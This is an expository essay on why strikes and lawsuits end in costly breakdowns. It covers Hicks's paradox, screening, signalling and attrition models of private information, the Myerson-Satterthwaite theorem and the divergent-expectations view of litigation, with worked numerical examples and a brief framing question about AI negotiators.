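# Private information and bargaining breakdowns: evidence from strikes, lawsuits and the laboratory, and how far it applies to AI negotiators

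## Why strikes and trials are hard to explain

A bargaining breakdown is a costly failure to agree when some agreement would have left both sides better off. It may be permanent, as when a buyer and a seller walk away from such a sale or a lawsuit ends in a trial. It may also be a delay, as in most strikes, which end in a contract but only after the workers have lost wages and the employer has lost output. In *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) group strikes with long legal battles and workplace grievances that go to arbitration, because in each case the parties would do better to settle on the same terms without the fight. This makes it hard to explain why they don't.

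The puzzle goes back to *The Theory of Wages* (Hicks, 1932), which treated a wage dispute as a comparison of costs. An employer facing a wage demand can concede and earn lower profits for a long time, or resist and lose production until the strike ends. The longer the strike it expects, the higher the wage it would pay to avoid one. The workers would stay out longer to avoid a low wage than a high one. On a graph of wage against strike length, the employer's curve rises and the workers' curve falls, so the two cross. The wage at the crossing is the most that skilful negotiators can get for the workers. If they ask for more, the employer refuses, because it expects the strike to collapse before conceding becomes cheaper than resisting.

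Striking does not normally improve on that wage. The employer pays to avoid future losses, and no offer it makes two weeks into a strike can recover the output already lost. The union is also weaker by then, because holding out for another five weeks is harder than holding out for the first five would have been. The wage it can negotiate therefore falls as the strike goes on. Hicks attributed most strikes to "faulty negotiation", in which the two sides disagree about how long the workers will last, and each waits in vain for the other to give way. On his account, they could always settle if they had adequate knowledge.

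Hicks allowed two exceptions. A union that never strikes may lose the ability to strike, so able leaders will call one now and then to keep the threat credible. Members may also overrule leaders who have already got the best terms on offer. Both exceptions are serious, but they depend on something outside the bargain itself, either future negotiations or a quarrel within the union, so the argument still holds for two parties with one contract at stake.

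Later economists applied this argument to their own theories. John Kennan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why are there strikes?* (2007), pointed out that anyone who can predict when a strike will occur and how it will end has also shown the parties how to avoid it, since they can agree on that ending in advance and keep the money the strike would have cost them. Tournadre and Villeval (2001), in *Learning from Strike*, give the problem its usual name, "Hicks's paradox", and state it in terms of Pareto optimality. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. A ten-week strike that ends in a 4% raise is not Pareto-optimal, because both sides would have been better off agreeing to the same raise on the first day.

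A theory of strikes can easily avoid the paradox by assumption. In Orley Ashenfelter and George Johnson's 1969 model, the firm maximises its profits, but the union members follow a fixed rule of starting with high expectations and lowering them as the strike goes on. In *Why Are There Strikes?*, Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas (2020) credit the model with useful predictions but say it avoids the problem, because only the firm is free to choose its best option. A full explanation has to show why two sides that both want to do as well as they can fail to take the eventual deal at the start.

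### A claim worth 100

Suppose a court will award a plaintiff exactly 100, and a trial would cost each side 10 in legal fees. If the case goes to trial, the plaintiff ends up with 90 and the defendant pays 110 in all.

The plaintiff should therefore accept any settlement above 90, and the defendant should agree to pay anything below 110. These two figures are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept rather than have no agreement. The range from 90 to 110 is the contract zone, which contains all the terms that both sides prefer to no agreement. It is 20 wide because the two sides would together spend 20 on the trial. That 20 is also the surplus, the total gain from an agreement. The 100 is not part of the surplus because it passes from the defendant to the plaintiff with or without a trial, whereas money spent on legal fees is lost to both sides.

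The two sides still have reason to disagree over the amount, because a settlement at 91 gives nearly all of the surplus to the defendant and one at 109 gives nearly all of it to the plaintiff. But wanting the larger share does not explain a trial, because a trial leaves no surplus to share. A plaintiff who holds out for 109 and ends up in court receives 90, which is less than the 91, 95 or 100 they turned down.

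The example also assumes complete information, which means that both sides know all these figures and each knows that the other knows them. Both conditions matter. If the defendant knows that the plaintiff's limit is 90, but the plaintiff believes the defendant has overestimated it at 105, the plaintiff may hold out for 105, hoping to profit from a mistake the defendant hasn't made.

Gans (2024), in *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, sets out the general case. Let *p* be the probability that the plaintiff wins, *J* the award if so, and *c*<sub>P</sub> and *c*<sub>D</sub> the trial costs of the plaintiff and the defendant. If both sides are risk-neutral, the plaintiff's reservation value is *pJ* − *c*<sub>P</sub> and the defendant's is *pJ* + *c*<sub>D</sub>. The contract zone between them is *c*<sub>P</sub> + *c*<sub>D</sub> wide, however strong or weak the claim,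 so there is a settlement both sides would accept as long as trial costs are above zero. If the two split the surplus equally, the defendant pays *pJ* + ½(*c*<sub>D</sub> − *c*<sub>P</sub>), which is 100 in the example. If the defendant's costs were 30 instead of 10, the payment would be 110, because the side with more to lose from a trial pays more to avoid one.

The loss in question is to the parties. Like other economists, Daughety and Reinganum (2012) call trials inefficient in *Settlement*, but they add that trials build up case law and that the prospect of one may make people more careful beforehand. A trial that costs the two litigants a combined 20 may have some value to everybody else. That value does not help explain the paradox, though, because the litigants decide whether to settle and they pay the fees.

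### Secrets and common ignorance

Real litigants do not know what the court will award, but this uncertainty alone does not explain why they go to trial. Suppose the court, instead of awarding 100 for certain, is equally likely to award 200 or nothing. Neither side can predict who will win, but the claim is still worth 100 on average. The plaintiff still expects 90 from a trial after costs, the defendant still expects to pay 110, and the contract zone is unchanged. Daughety and Reinganum make the general point that two sides who agree about the likely outcome of a trial have no rational reason to pay for one.

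It matters who is ignorant of what. Daughety and Reinganum use an invented lawsuit to show the difference between shared uncertainty and private information. Pat, an inventor, shows an improved tool to the Delta Company, which replies that the tool is unlikely to be profitable. Some years later Pat finds Delta's slightly modified version in wide use and sues. Delta is clearly liable, but how much it owes is unsettled. Nobody can be sure how the court will apportion the tool's revenues and costs, and the two lawyers have much the same estimate of what it will do with any given set of accounts. This is shared uncertainty, because both sides are equally ignorant. But only Delta knows what it earned from the tool. Its profits are private information, a fact that bears on the bargain and that only one side knows.

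A second illustration, credited to the economist John Roberts, is a card game. If all the cards are dealt face up, the players have complete information. If some are dealt face down and nobody may look at them, the players share the same uncertainty. If each player may look at their own face-down cards, each has private information. The players then know different things, though none necessarily has an advantage, and each must infer what they can about the others' cards from their bets.

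A numerical version of Pat's lawsuit shows how the two sorts of ignorance differ. Suppose that the court will award 60 if Delta's profits were low and 140 if they were high, that Pat thinks the two equally likely, and that a trial again costs each side 10. Pat's claim is still worth 100 on average, but Delta knows whether its profits were low or high. It will pay at most 70 if they were low and at most 150 if they were high. Pat expects 90 from a trial after costs and, given what she knows, has no reason to take less. So if profits were low, she will reject everything Delta is willing to pay. Yet a contract zone exists, because if she had known that profits were low, she would have accepted anything above 50, and the two could have settled at 60.

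Delta could tell Pat that its profits were low, but she knows it would say the same if they were high. In Ausubel and colleagues' view, the trouble arises because the parties have to learn about each other before they can find terms that suit both, but each has a motive to mislead. A lecture on bargaining from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) adds that one side may reject even a good enough offer, hoping that the other will take the refusal as a sign of strength and make a better one.

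This is why the advice to "reduce uncertainty" is ambiguous. Opening Delta's books to Pat would remove the obstacle in the last example, but giving both sides a better forecast of the judge's decision may change only the amount paid. Gans analyses this second case for software that predicts verdicts, assuming that its predictions are always right. If the two sides already share an estimate of the odds, they settle with or without the software. In the even-chance example, a forecast would lead the defendant to pay 200 or nothing instead of 100. The parties would not buy the forecast, because settling without it also saves its price. The forecast can turn a trial into a settlement only if the two sides start with different estimates.

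Removing shared uncertainty could even weaken the incentive to settle. Suppose both sides dislike risk, and each would give up 5 to escape the gamble between 200 and nothing. The plaintiff would then accept 85 and the defendant would pay up to 115, so the contract zone would be 30 wide. A reliable forecast that the plaintiff will win moves the zone to between 190 and 210, which brings it back to 20 wide and removes a third of the incentive to settle. The remaining 20 is still a good reason to settle, so the example doesn't show that better forecasts cause trials. It does mean that evidence about one sort of uncertainty is poor evidence about the other.

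### What strikes and trials leave on record

Strikes and lawsuits supply most of the field evidence on breakdowns, but they are different kinds of event. A strike is a delay, and researchers can measure its length in days. In *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes*, Cramton and Tracy (2002) model a strike as using up the surplus in proportion to its length. The surplus is what the firm and the workers together receive under a new contract, minus what they together receive during the dispute. If the new contract was to run for 150 weeks, a 15-week strike destroys about a tenth of the surplus, and the two sides divide the rest. Researchers can therefore record a duration and a wage for each strike and study how the two are related. The agreed wage also makes strikes harder to explain because, as Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019) observe in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, the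 two sides could almost always have reached the same agreement much earlier.

Strike records miss some breakdowns. In many countries workers may stay on the job under an expired contract while talks continue, which economists call a holdout. A holdout costs less than a strike but still delays a settlement, and Cramton and Tracy describe how workers can make it expensive by doing exactly what the old contract requires and no more. A year with few strikes may therefore have had many holdouts.

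In most models of litigation, Daughety and Reinganum explain, the parties have a last chance to negotiate, after which they either drop the case or pay for a trial. In the example above, going to trial loses the whole 20, whereas a strike would have reduced it week by week. (In practice, litigants can settle halfway through a trial, but by then they have spent part of the money that a settlement was meant to save.) Unlike a strike, a trial also produces a verdict from an outsider who has looked at the evidence, so a researcher can check whether the side that refused to settle had the better case.

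Trial records may not represent disputes in general, because settlement is not random. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, note that there is usually very little information about the cases that settled. Even the settlement rate is hard to measure. Around two-thirds is a better estimate for American cases than the 99% that earlier scholars inferred from a trial rate of about 1%. Their figure included the many cases that judges dispose of on motions, without a trial or a settlement.

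Records of strikes and trials don't show what the parties knew or believed while they were bargaining. Researchers who work with strike data have to use proxies for this information, which Tournadre and Villeval give as a reason to turn to the laboratory, where an experimenter decides who knows what. This gap matters because the leading explanations of breakdown differ on what the parties knew and believed. One is that a party conceals a fact that the right terms depend on, and the other side can learn it, or come to believe it, only through a costly dispute. Another is that a plaintiff and a defendant with no secrets from each other estimate the same case differently, and together expect so much from the court that no settlement satisfies both. A third is that people reject terms they think are unfair even when they know every fact. Chun and colleagues warn that outsiders can find it hard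 to tell a concealed fact from an honest difference of opinion.

All this work is about people. It leaves open whether AI negotiators, language models that make, accept and reject offers for a person or organisation, would also break off fewer negotiations if they faced less uncertainty.

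## The first view: one side knows something the other does not

Private information is one answer to Kennan's objection that a predictable strike is an avoidable one. Suppose only the firm knows what it can afford. Like Delta in Pat's lawsuit, a prosperous firm will claim to be struggling if asked. But a stoppage costs a struggling firm less, so only a struggling firm will sit through a strike to get a low wage. The two sides can't agree on the low wage at the start because, until the firm has sat through the strike, the union has no reason to believe it is struggling.

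Cramton and Tracy (1992), in *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining*, present this view as an improvement on Ashenfelter and Johnson because it explains the fall in the union's demands as a result of bargaining instead of assuming it. The same reasoning applies if union leaders know what the firm will pay but their members do not. In both cases, it holds only if the uninformed side cannot easily verify the facts.

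*Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data* (Kennan and Wilson, 1989) compares three types of model built on this idea: screening, signalling and attrition. The three make different predictions about how often strikes happen, how long they last and what wage ends them.

### Screening: a surplus of 100 or 40

In a screening model, the uninformed side makes demands that only some types of opponent will accept, and learns from the answers. Suppose an agreement between a firm and a union would create a surplus of either 100 or 40, both equally likely, and only the firm knows which. The union can make one demand before a strike and another after it. The strike destroys a quarter of the surplus, so a demand for 40 after the strike is worth only 30 to the union.

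The union works backward from what it would do after a strike. If it concludes from a refusal that the surplus is 40, it will then ask for 40. A firm with 100 can foresee this. If it waited, it would keep 60 out of every 100 on the three-quarters that remain after the strike, which is 45. So it will accept any opening demand that leaves it at least 45, and the most the union can ask is 55. A firm with 40 cannot pay 55, so it refuses and takes the strike.

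The union thus gets 55 half the time and 30 the other half, an average of 42.5. This is more than the 40 it would get for certain by asking for 40 at once, so it asks for 55, and half of all negotiations lead to a strike. Asking for more than 55 brings in less on average, because some of the firms with 100 would then refuse as well. Ausubel and colleagues derive the general rule that the highest demand a firm will accept is a weighted average of its own value and the demand it expects next, which here is 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 40 = 55.

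Neither side has made a mistake. The union knows that a strike would waste 10 and will happen half the time, but it accepts the risk to get more from the firms that can pay more. Those firms benefit a good deal from their secret, because a firm with 100 keeps 45, whereas a union that knew the firm had 100 could have demanded all of it.

Now let the high value be 60 instead of 100. A firm with 60 would pay at most 45 to avoid the strike, and the union would get 37.5 on average by asking for 45. It does better by asking for 40 at once, so there is no strike. This change lowers the average surplus as well as the uncertainty. Values of 80 and 60 reduce only the uncertainty, since they have the same average as 100 and 40, and the union again settles at once, this time for 60. With two equally likely values, the union gains by risking a strike only if the higher is more than double the lower.

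In *Strikes and Wages*, Card (1988) finds a similar threshold when the firm's productivity can take any value in a range and the union can commit to its demand. The threshold is a third of the gap between average productivity at the firm and the wage that workers could earn elsewhere. If productivity never differs from its average by more than this, the union makes a demand that every firm will accept. Suppose the gap is 30% of average productivity, so the threshold is 10%. If productivity can be up to 12.5% above or below average, the chance of a strike is 15%, and if it can be up to 20% above or below, the chance is 37.5%.

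### Signalling: a firm that waits

In a signalling model, the informed side makes its position believable by taking a costly step. In Cramton and Tracy's strike model, the union opens with a demand and the firm can then delay its reply as long as it likes. The delay is informative because waiting costs more for a firm with more to lose.

If firms' surpluses are spread evenly from 40 to 100, output stops during a strike, and strikers have no other income, the model gives an opening demand of about 39, half the surplus of a firm with 78. Firms with 78 or more accept. A firm with a smaller surplus *v* waits for a fraction (78 − *v*)/78 of the contract, then offers half of *v*, and the union agrees. A firm with 60 therefore waits for 23% of the contract and settles at 30. This leaves it with about 23, against 21 if it had accepted the opening demand. A firm with 90 would keep 46 if it also waited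 and settled at 30, but 51 if it accepted at once. A firm with 40 waits for almost half the contract and settles at 20.

So the wage falls steadily as the strike lengthens. About 63% of negotiations in this example involve a dispute, and Cramton and Tracy prove that a wider spread of possible surpluses makes disputes longer and more frequent. In their model, disputes shrink towards zero length as the uncertainty disappears, but the share of negotiations with a dispute never drops below one half. Better information might therefore save most of the cost of disputes while barely reducing their number.

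A count of strikes may also mislead because the union in this model can choose a holdout instead, working under the expired contract while it bargains. It prefers to strike when the wage under that contract is low compared with what it could win. Inflation that erodes the old wage can therefore turn holdouts into strikes even if uncertainty hasn't changed.

### Attrition: a prize that only one side can have

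The biologist John Maynard Smith devised the war of attrition in 1974 to model animals fighting over territory. *Wage Strikes in 1880s America* (Geraghty and Wiseman, 2007) applies it to disputes between an employer and workers over a single proposed wage change. The prize is indivisible, so one side gets all of it. Each day of the dispute costs both sides money, and neither knows exactly how much it costs the other.

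Each side has to decide how long to hold out. If winning is worth 100 to the workers and a day on strike costs them 5, another day is worthwhile if they think there is at least a 5% chance that the employer will give in that day. A side with lower daily costs will continue at lower odds, so it tends to outlast the other. Because sides with high costs drop out early, the longer an opponent holds out, the more likely it is that its costs are low.

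In June 1884 nearly 1,800 coal miners in Ohio's Hocking Valley struck against a wage cut. The mine operators thought the men could not last long and spent the first two weeks waiting for them to submit. The strike lasted nearly ten months, and then the miners went back to work on the operators' terms. A strike like this is hard to explain with a model in which only one side has private information.

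A war of attrition should last longer when the prize is large relative to the daily costs and when the two sides are evenly matched. Compromises should be rare. The final wage should be either the employer's figure or the workers', and should not move gradually from one to the other as the weeks pass. The model's weak point is its assumption that the prize cannot be divided, because by the logic of Hicks's paradox, the two sides should split the difference on the first day. Geraghty and Wiseman attribute the all-or-nothing strikes of the 1880s to distrust between the parties, the absence of impartial arbitrators and the small surplus to divide. Those may be good reasons, but they are historical explanations from outside the model.

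### A defendant who knows its chances

In a strike, the firm's private information is about how much it can pay, which does not change what the workers could earn elsewhere. If a defendant in a lawsuit knows that it has a strong case, however, it expects a trial to cost it little, and the trial is also worth less to the plaintiff.

Bebchuk (1984), in *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information*, gave the standard screening model of this situation. The defendant knows its chance of losing, while the plaintiff knows only how that chance varies across defendants. The plaintiff makes one final demand, and a defendant accepts if the demand is no more than its expected loss at trial plus its legal costs. Each demand therefore sets a cutoff *q*, where defendants whose chance of losing is above *q* settle and those below it go to court.

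To find the best demand, suppose the plaintiff raises it slightly. Every defendant who still accepts pays a little more. But a few defendants at the cutoff now refuse, and each refusal costs the plaintiff *C*, the joint legal costs of the two sides, because the demand had captured everything that the defendant at the cutoff would have paid to avoid trial. At the optimum the gain and the loss balance. Gelbach (2013), in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff’s Win Rate*, gives the condition, which in simpler notation is

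1 − *F*(*q*) = (*C*/*J*) × *f*(*q*),

where *J* is the damages, *F*(*q*) is the share of defendants below the cutoff and *f*(*q*) is the density of defendants at it.

If defendants' chances of losing are spread evenly over a range of width *W*, then *f* is 1/*W* and the condition puts the cutoff *C*/*J* below the top of the range. Defendants within that distance of the top settle, and the rest, a share of 1 − (*C*/*J*)/*W*, go to trial. When *W* is no greater than *C*/*J*, the plaintiff makes a demand that every defendant accepts.

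Suppose damages are 100 and the two sides split joint costs of 20 equally. If the defendant's chance of losing lies between 0.40 and 0.65, the plaintiff demands 55. Defendants below a cutoff of 0.45 refuse, and 20% of cases go to trial. If the range is 0.30 to 0.70, the demand rises to 60, the cutoff to 0.50, and the share of cases going to trial to 50%. Raising joint costs to 40 would eliminate trials in both examples.

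The defendants who go to court are those with strong cases. In the example with the wider range, their chance of losing runs from 0.30 to 0.50 and averages 0.40, so plaintiffs win 40% of the cases that go to trial. They would have won half if every case had gone to trial. The plaintiff can work this out, and after a refusal it still expects 30 from a trial after costs, so its threat to go to court is credible. Daughety and Reinganum (2014), in *Settlement and Trial*, note that most models assume such a threat is credible. Barry Nalebuff's 1987 model drops that assumption, which makes the plaintiff bargain harder.

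Reinganum and Wilde, in *Settlement and Litigation Under Alternative Legal Systems*, reverse the roles. Their plaintiff knows the true damages, while the defendant knows only the range. This is a signalling model because the plaintiff, who has the private information, makes the demand. Suppose liability is certain, damages lie between 90 and 110, and a trial costs each side 10. A plaintiff with damages of 90 demands 100, one with 100 demands 110, and one with 110 demands 120, so the defendant can infer the damages from the demand.

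The defendant cannot accept every demand, however, or every plaintiff would ask for 120. It has to reject higher demands more often, just often enough to make exaggeration unprofitable. If damages exceed the lowest possible figure by *x*, the chance of rejection is 1 − e<sup>−*x*/*C*</sup>. The defendant always accepts 100, rejects 110 in 39% of cases and rejects 120 in 63%. A plaintiff with damages of 90 who asked for 110 would average about 98, less than the 100 they could have had for sure. A plaintiff with damages of 100 does better by asking for 110, because if the demand is rejected, the court will award them more than it would award a plaintiff with damages of 90.

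As a result, any honest plaintiff with damages above the minimum does worse than if the defendant could see the damages directly. Daughety and Reinganum explain that such a plaintiff may still be unable to prove the damages cheaply. Reinganum and Wilde show that, if both parties are risk-neutral, the chance of a trial is the same whoever bears the legal costs, so making the loser pay both sides' costs would not help.

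### When no procedure can prevent breakdowns

In these examples, someone chooses to risk a breakdown in the hope of better terms. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that sometimes no procedure can remove that risk, whether it uses a mediator or sealed bids.

Their theorem concerns a seller and a buyer who each know what an object is worth to themselves but not to the other. The two values are independent, so neither party can infer the other's value from their own. Each value can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the ranges overlap so that a gain from trade is possible but not certain. Both parties are risk-neutral and take part voluntarily, and no outsider subsidises the deal. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can ensure that the two trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

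In the proof that Ausubel and colleagues give, a procedure can make honesty the best policy for both sides only if it rewards each side as if that side collected the entire gain from the trade. The procedure would then have to pay out twice what the trade creates. Entry fees could cover the shortfall, but fees high enough to do so would drive away the most reluctant sellers and buyers, who expect little from taking part.

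Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Even the best possible procedure then loses 16% of the potential gains, because trade takes place only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by more than 25. One procedure that achieves this result is for both to submit sealed offers and, if the buyer's is higher, to trade at the price halfway between them. A seller who values the object at 40 will ask for about 52, and a buyer who values it at 60 will bid about 48. They miss a deal worth 20 because each misstated their value to get a better price.

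Private information makes breakdowns inevitable only under certain conditions, though people often take the theorem to mean that it always does. In the strike example, both sides know that the surplus is at least 40, so a rule fixing the union's share at 40 would always produce agreement. Strikes happen because the union wants more than that. If the parties know each other's values but not each other's costs of delay, setting a price between the two values also avoids any loss.

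Settling a lawsuit also brings a certain gain, the legal costs saved, but that may not be enough for every case to settle. For that to happen, all defendants must pay the same amount, because otherwise they would all pose as the type that pays least. Suppose the defendant's chance of losing ranges from 0.20 to 0.80, with damages of 100 and costs of 10 each as before. The defendant with the best case will pay no more than 30, but a plaintiff who took every case to court would net 40 on average. No single payment is acceptable to both, so some cases must go to trial under any procedure.

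George Akerlof's used-car market is the extreme version of this problem. Suppose only the seller knows a car's quality. The car is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the seller, and is always worth one and a half times as much to the buyer. At a price of 60, only sellers who value their cars below 60 will sell. Those cars are worth an average of 30 to the sellers and 45 to the buyers, so buyers would expect to overpay. The same happens at any positive price, so no cars are sold, although every car could be sold at a price that benefits both sides.

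### What the records should show

The best-known prediction is that more uncertainty brings more breakdowns. It holds in both worked examples and in the models of Card and of Cramton and Tracy. It also suggests that rules requiring disclosure should reduce breakdowns. In a 1989 model by Joel Sobel, which Daughety and Reinganum summarise, forcing the defendant to disclose what it knows always makes a trial less likely, though it also shifts money from the defendant to the plaintiff.

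But the effect of more uncertainty depends on the model and on how uncertainty is defined. In the screening models, reducing uncertainty that is already below the threshold changes nothing, because there were no breakdowns to prevent. Daughety and Reinganum (2013), in *Revelation and Suppression of Private Information in Settlement Bargaining Models*, point out that the rejection rule in the signalling model of lawsuits depends on the lowest and highest possible damages but not on how likely the values in between are. A wider range brings more trials in this model, but greater uncertainty within the same range can bring fewer. In the earlier example, where damages are between 90 and 110, about 39% of cases go to trial if nearly all plaintiffs have damages close to 100. If half have damages close to 90 and half close to 110, the defendant is less sure what it faces, yet only about 32% go to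 trial.

Screening and signalling models both predict that, among firms that look alike to the union at the outset, longer strikes end in lower wages. A visibly rich firm may well pay more after a long strike than a visibly poor one pays after none. The fall in wages may also be very small. In one of Card's numerical cases, with risk-averse workers and a 15% chance of a strike, the longest strikes last about half the contract period and lower the wage by only about 1%. An economist could easily miss so small a fall in real data, which may help explain why Card did not find one in Canadian contracts.

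The predicted fall in wages also assumes that a strike costs the same each week. A firm with a month's stock in its warehouse loses little at first and a lot later, so the union's position may improve with time. *Wage Bargaining with Time Varying Threats* uses such changes to explain why wages might not fall with the length of a strike. This explanation is reasonable but makes the theory harder to refute, since a rising wage no longer counts against it unless the researcher can measure those costs.

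This view predicts that the informed side wins more often at trial than it would if every case went to court. Klerman, Lee and Liu (2018), in *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, object that the models behind this prediction give one party all the information and the other none, which they call extreme and unrealistic. A sacked employee who sues for discrimination knows more about how the supervisor behaved, the employer knows more about how the employee's work compared with other people's, and each knows something about both. When they model this kind of overlapping knowledge, the cases that reach trial tend to be close ones. If one side makes a single final offer, that side wins most of the trials, because it uses the offer to settle the cases it would probably lose.

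### Who makes the offers, and can they stick to them?

That result illustrates a wider objection, that the bargaining rules assumed in these models determine their conclusions. In the strike example, if the firm rather than the union makes the single final offer, the firm offers slightly more than it knows the workers could earn elsewhere, and they accept. There are no strikes, even though the firm has as much private information as before.

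The model's main predictions about lawsuits are more robust to the same change. If the informed defendant makes the final offer in the Bebchuk example, which is the signalling version of the model, the share of cases that go to trial rises from 20% to 43% for the narrower range and from 50% to 57% for the wider one. Plaintiffs win about 45% of the trials in the wider range instead of 40%. More uncertainty still means more trials, and the defendants who go to court still have better cases than average, because the plaintiff's own prospects depend on what the defendant privately knows. The plaintiff therefore cannot safely accept a low offer, whoever proposes it.

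The other half of the objection concerns commitment. If the union could commit to striking for the whole contract unless it got 100, it would average 50, and half of its negotiations would fail for good. But once a firm has refused, the union would rather take 40 than nothing, and the firm knows it. If the union can instead revise its demand after losing only a hundredth of the surplus, its first demand falls to 40.6, and screening earns it only 0.1 more than asking for 40 at once. Strikes still occur half the time, but they end almost immediately. Economists call this the Coase conjecture, after Ronald Coase, who made the argument about a monopolist that cannot stop itself from cutting its price.

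The sealed offers described earlier have the same flaw. In 7 cases out of 32, the two offers show that a worthwhile trade exists, but the rules still forbid it. Cramton and Tracy acknowledge a related criticism of their signalling model, which assumes that a union can hold to its demand until the firm replies, even though the union would want to lower it as soon as the firm refused. They keep the assumption because it makes the model simple and its results sensible, and they cite work showing that other strategies can produce nearly the same outcome without it.

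Courts supply the commitment that the lawsuit models need by setting a trial date, because somebody has to make the last offer before it. Daughety and Reinganum add that a defendant who owes no interest on the award gains by delay, so the parties may not both want to settle early, which gives the court a reason to set a date. Kathryn Spier's 1992 model allows many rounds of demands before that date. Some cases settle at once, others settle just before trial, and some go to trial. Another model lets the litigants choose when to make their proposals, and the outcome is the same as with a single final offer. A strike has no such deadline and the union can lower its demand at any time, so the private-information explanation of long strikes needs a further reason why the union does not.

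## The second view: the two sides estimate the same case differently

A lawsuit can also go to trial when neither side is hiding anything. Suppose both lawyers have read the same file, but the plaintiff's lawyer puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 75% and the defendant's lawyer puts it at 45%. If the award would be 100 and a trial costs each side 10, the plaintiff will take no less than 65 and the defendant will pay no more than 55. Settling would save them a combined 20 whatever the true odds are, but no payment is acceptable to both. Economists call this divergent expectations.

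In this view, each side turns down the other's best offer because it expects to do better in court. In the screening and signalling models, by contrast, a settlement that suits both sides exists, but one side risks a trial to get better terms.

### How far apart must the estimates be?

Let *p*<sub>P</sub> be the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff wins, and *p*<sub>D</sub> the defendant's estimate of the same chance. The award is *J*. Each side pays either its share of the cost of a trial, *c*, or its share of the cost of settling, *s*. The least the plaintiff will accept is *p*<sub>P</sub>*J* − *c*<sub>P</sub> + *s*<sub>P</sub>, and the most the defendant will pay is *p*<sub>D</sub>*J* + *c*<sub>D</sub> − *s*<sub>D</sub>. They cannot settle if the first figure is higher than the second, which happens when

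*p*<sub>P</sub> − *p*<sub>D</sub> > (*C* − *S*)/*J*,

where *C* is the joint cost of a trial and *S* is the joint cost of settling. If settling is free, the threshold in the example is 20/100, or 0.2. The two lawyers are 0.3 apart, so the case goes to trial.

Landes (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of the Courts*, derived a condition of this kind for criminal cases, in work that first appeared in 1971. In his model, the prosecutor has a limited budget and wants to maximize the total of expected sentences. A trial uses money that could secure convictions elsewhere, so the prosecutor accepts a shorter sentence in return for a guilty plea. The defendant pleads guilty if the offer is better than the gamble of a trial. When both sides estimate the same probability of conviction, they reach a deal unless the defendant likes risk.

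Two years later, Posner (1973) extended the economic analysis to legal procedure in general in *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration*. He took the aim of procedure to be minimizing the sum of the costs of wrong decisions and the costs of running the courts. Settlements are usually cheaper than trials, so he needed to know what makes people settle. J. P. Gould published a similar analysis the same year, and economists now speak of the Landes-Posner-Gould condition.

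Under this condition, higher costs make a trial less likely and a larger award makes it more likely. If the award were 1,000 and costs stayed the same, a gap of just over 0.02 would be enough to send the case to court. But costs usually rise too, because, as Posner observes, litigants tend to spend more when more is at stake.

### Cases on a line

The condition takes the two estimates as given. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, derived the estimates from the facts of the case, so they could predict which disputes would reach trial.

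They picture every dispute of a certain kind as a point on a line. In an example from Klerman and colleagues, the disputes are over traffic accidents, and a case's position on the line is the speed of the defendant's car. The legal standard is a limit of 30 miles per hour, and a driver is liable only for exceeding it. Anyone who knew the true speed could therefore predict the verdict.

Neither party knows the true speed. The driver remembers a glance at the speedometer, the plaintiff saw the car coming, and both have talked to witnesses. Each forms an estimate that equals the true speed plus an error. The two errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. Neither party is biased, so each errs in its own favour half the time.

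Both sides know that their estimates may be wrong and allow for this when they work out the odds. A party whose estimate is *e* puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at Φ((*e* − 30)/*σ*), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. An estimate at the limit of 30 gives a chance of 50%, an estimate one standard deviation above it gives 84%, and an estimate two standard deviations above it gives 98%. The same disagreement about speed therefore produces a large disagreement about the odds if the car was near the limit, and hardly any if it was far above or below.

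Most other models of litigation start from the plaintiff's chance of winning and leave out the facts behind it. Klerman and Lee suggest a reason why Priest and Klein started from the facts instead. If the true chance is 98% and estimates can be off by five points either way, some estimates will be above 100%. A fact such as speed has no such ceiling, so the errors in estimating it can be the same size in every case.

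In this example, the threshold is again 0.2 and *σ* is 4 mph. The plaintiff's estimate of the speed is 2 mph too high and the defendant's is 2 mph too low, so each is off by half a standard deviation. If the true speed was 30, the plaintiff believes it was 32 and puts its chance of winning at 69%, while the defendant believes it was 28 and puts the plaintiff's chance at 31%. The plaintiff wants at least 59 and the defendant will pay at most 41, so they don't settle. If the true speed was 38, they put the plaintiff's chance at 99% and 93%. The plaintiff will then accept 89 and the defendant would pay up to 103, so they settle. The table gives the gap between the two estimated chances for three speeds, first with these errors and then with *σ* and both errors halved.

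| True speed | Each side 2 mph out (*σ* = 4) | Each side 1 mph out (*σ* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 0.38, trial | 0.38, trial |
| 34 mph | 0.24, trial | 0.06, settlement |
| 38 mph | 0.06, settlement | almost 0, settlement |

Halving the errors lets the parties settle the case at 34 mph but not the one at 30 mph, the speed limit. Their two estimates of that car's speed are now only 2 mph apart instead of 4, but they are still on opposite sides of the limit, and each party trusts its own estimate twice as much as before.

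The errors in the table push the two sides apart, but in the model errors are random. In half of all disputes the plaintiff is the less optimistic side, and the case settles. With a threshold of 0.2, a case exactly at the limit goes to trial 32% of the time, whatever the value of *σ*. The rate falls to about 24% one standard deviation from the limit and 9% two standard deviations away. Better estimates therefore reduce the number of trials only by narrowing the range of speeds where a serious disagreement is likely.

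As the band narrows, the plaintiffs' share of trial victories moves towards half. Suppose the disputes involve speeds from 20 to 50 mph, and their number rises steadily from none at 20 to a peak at 50. If every dispute went to trial, plaintiffs would win 89% of them. When *σ* is 4, about 9% of disputes go to trial and plaintiffs win 69% of the trials. When *σ* is 2, the figures are 4.5% and 60%, and when it is 1, they are 2.3% and 55%. The share falls because the closest cases are split almost evenly between the two sides of the limit. Cars at 45 mph outnumber cars at 25 by five to one, but cars at 31 outnumber cars at 29 by only eleven to nine.

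All of this depends on the two sides' errors being independent. If both sides relied on the same faulty speed camera, they would make the same error and settle.

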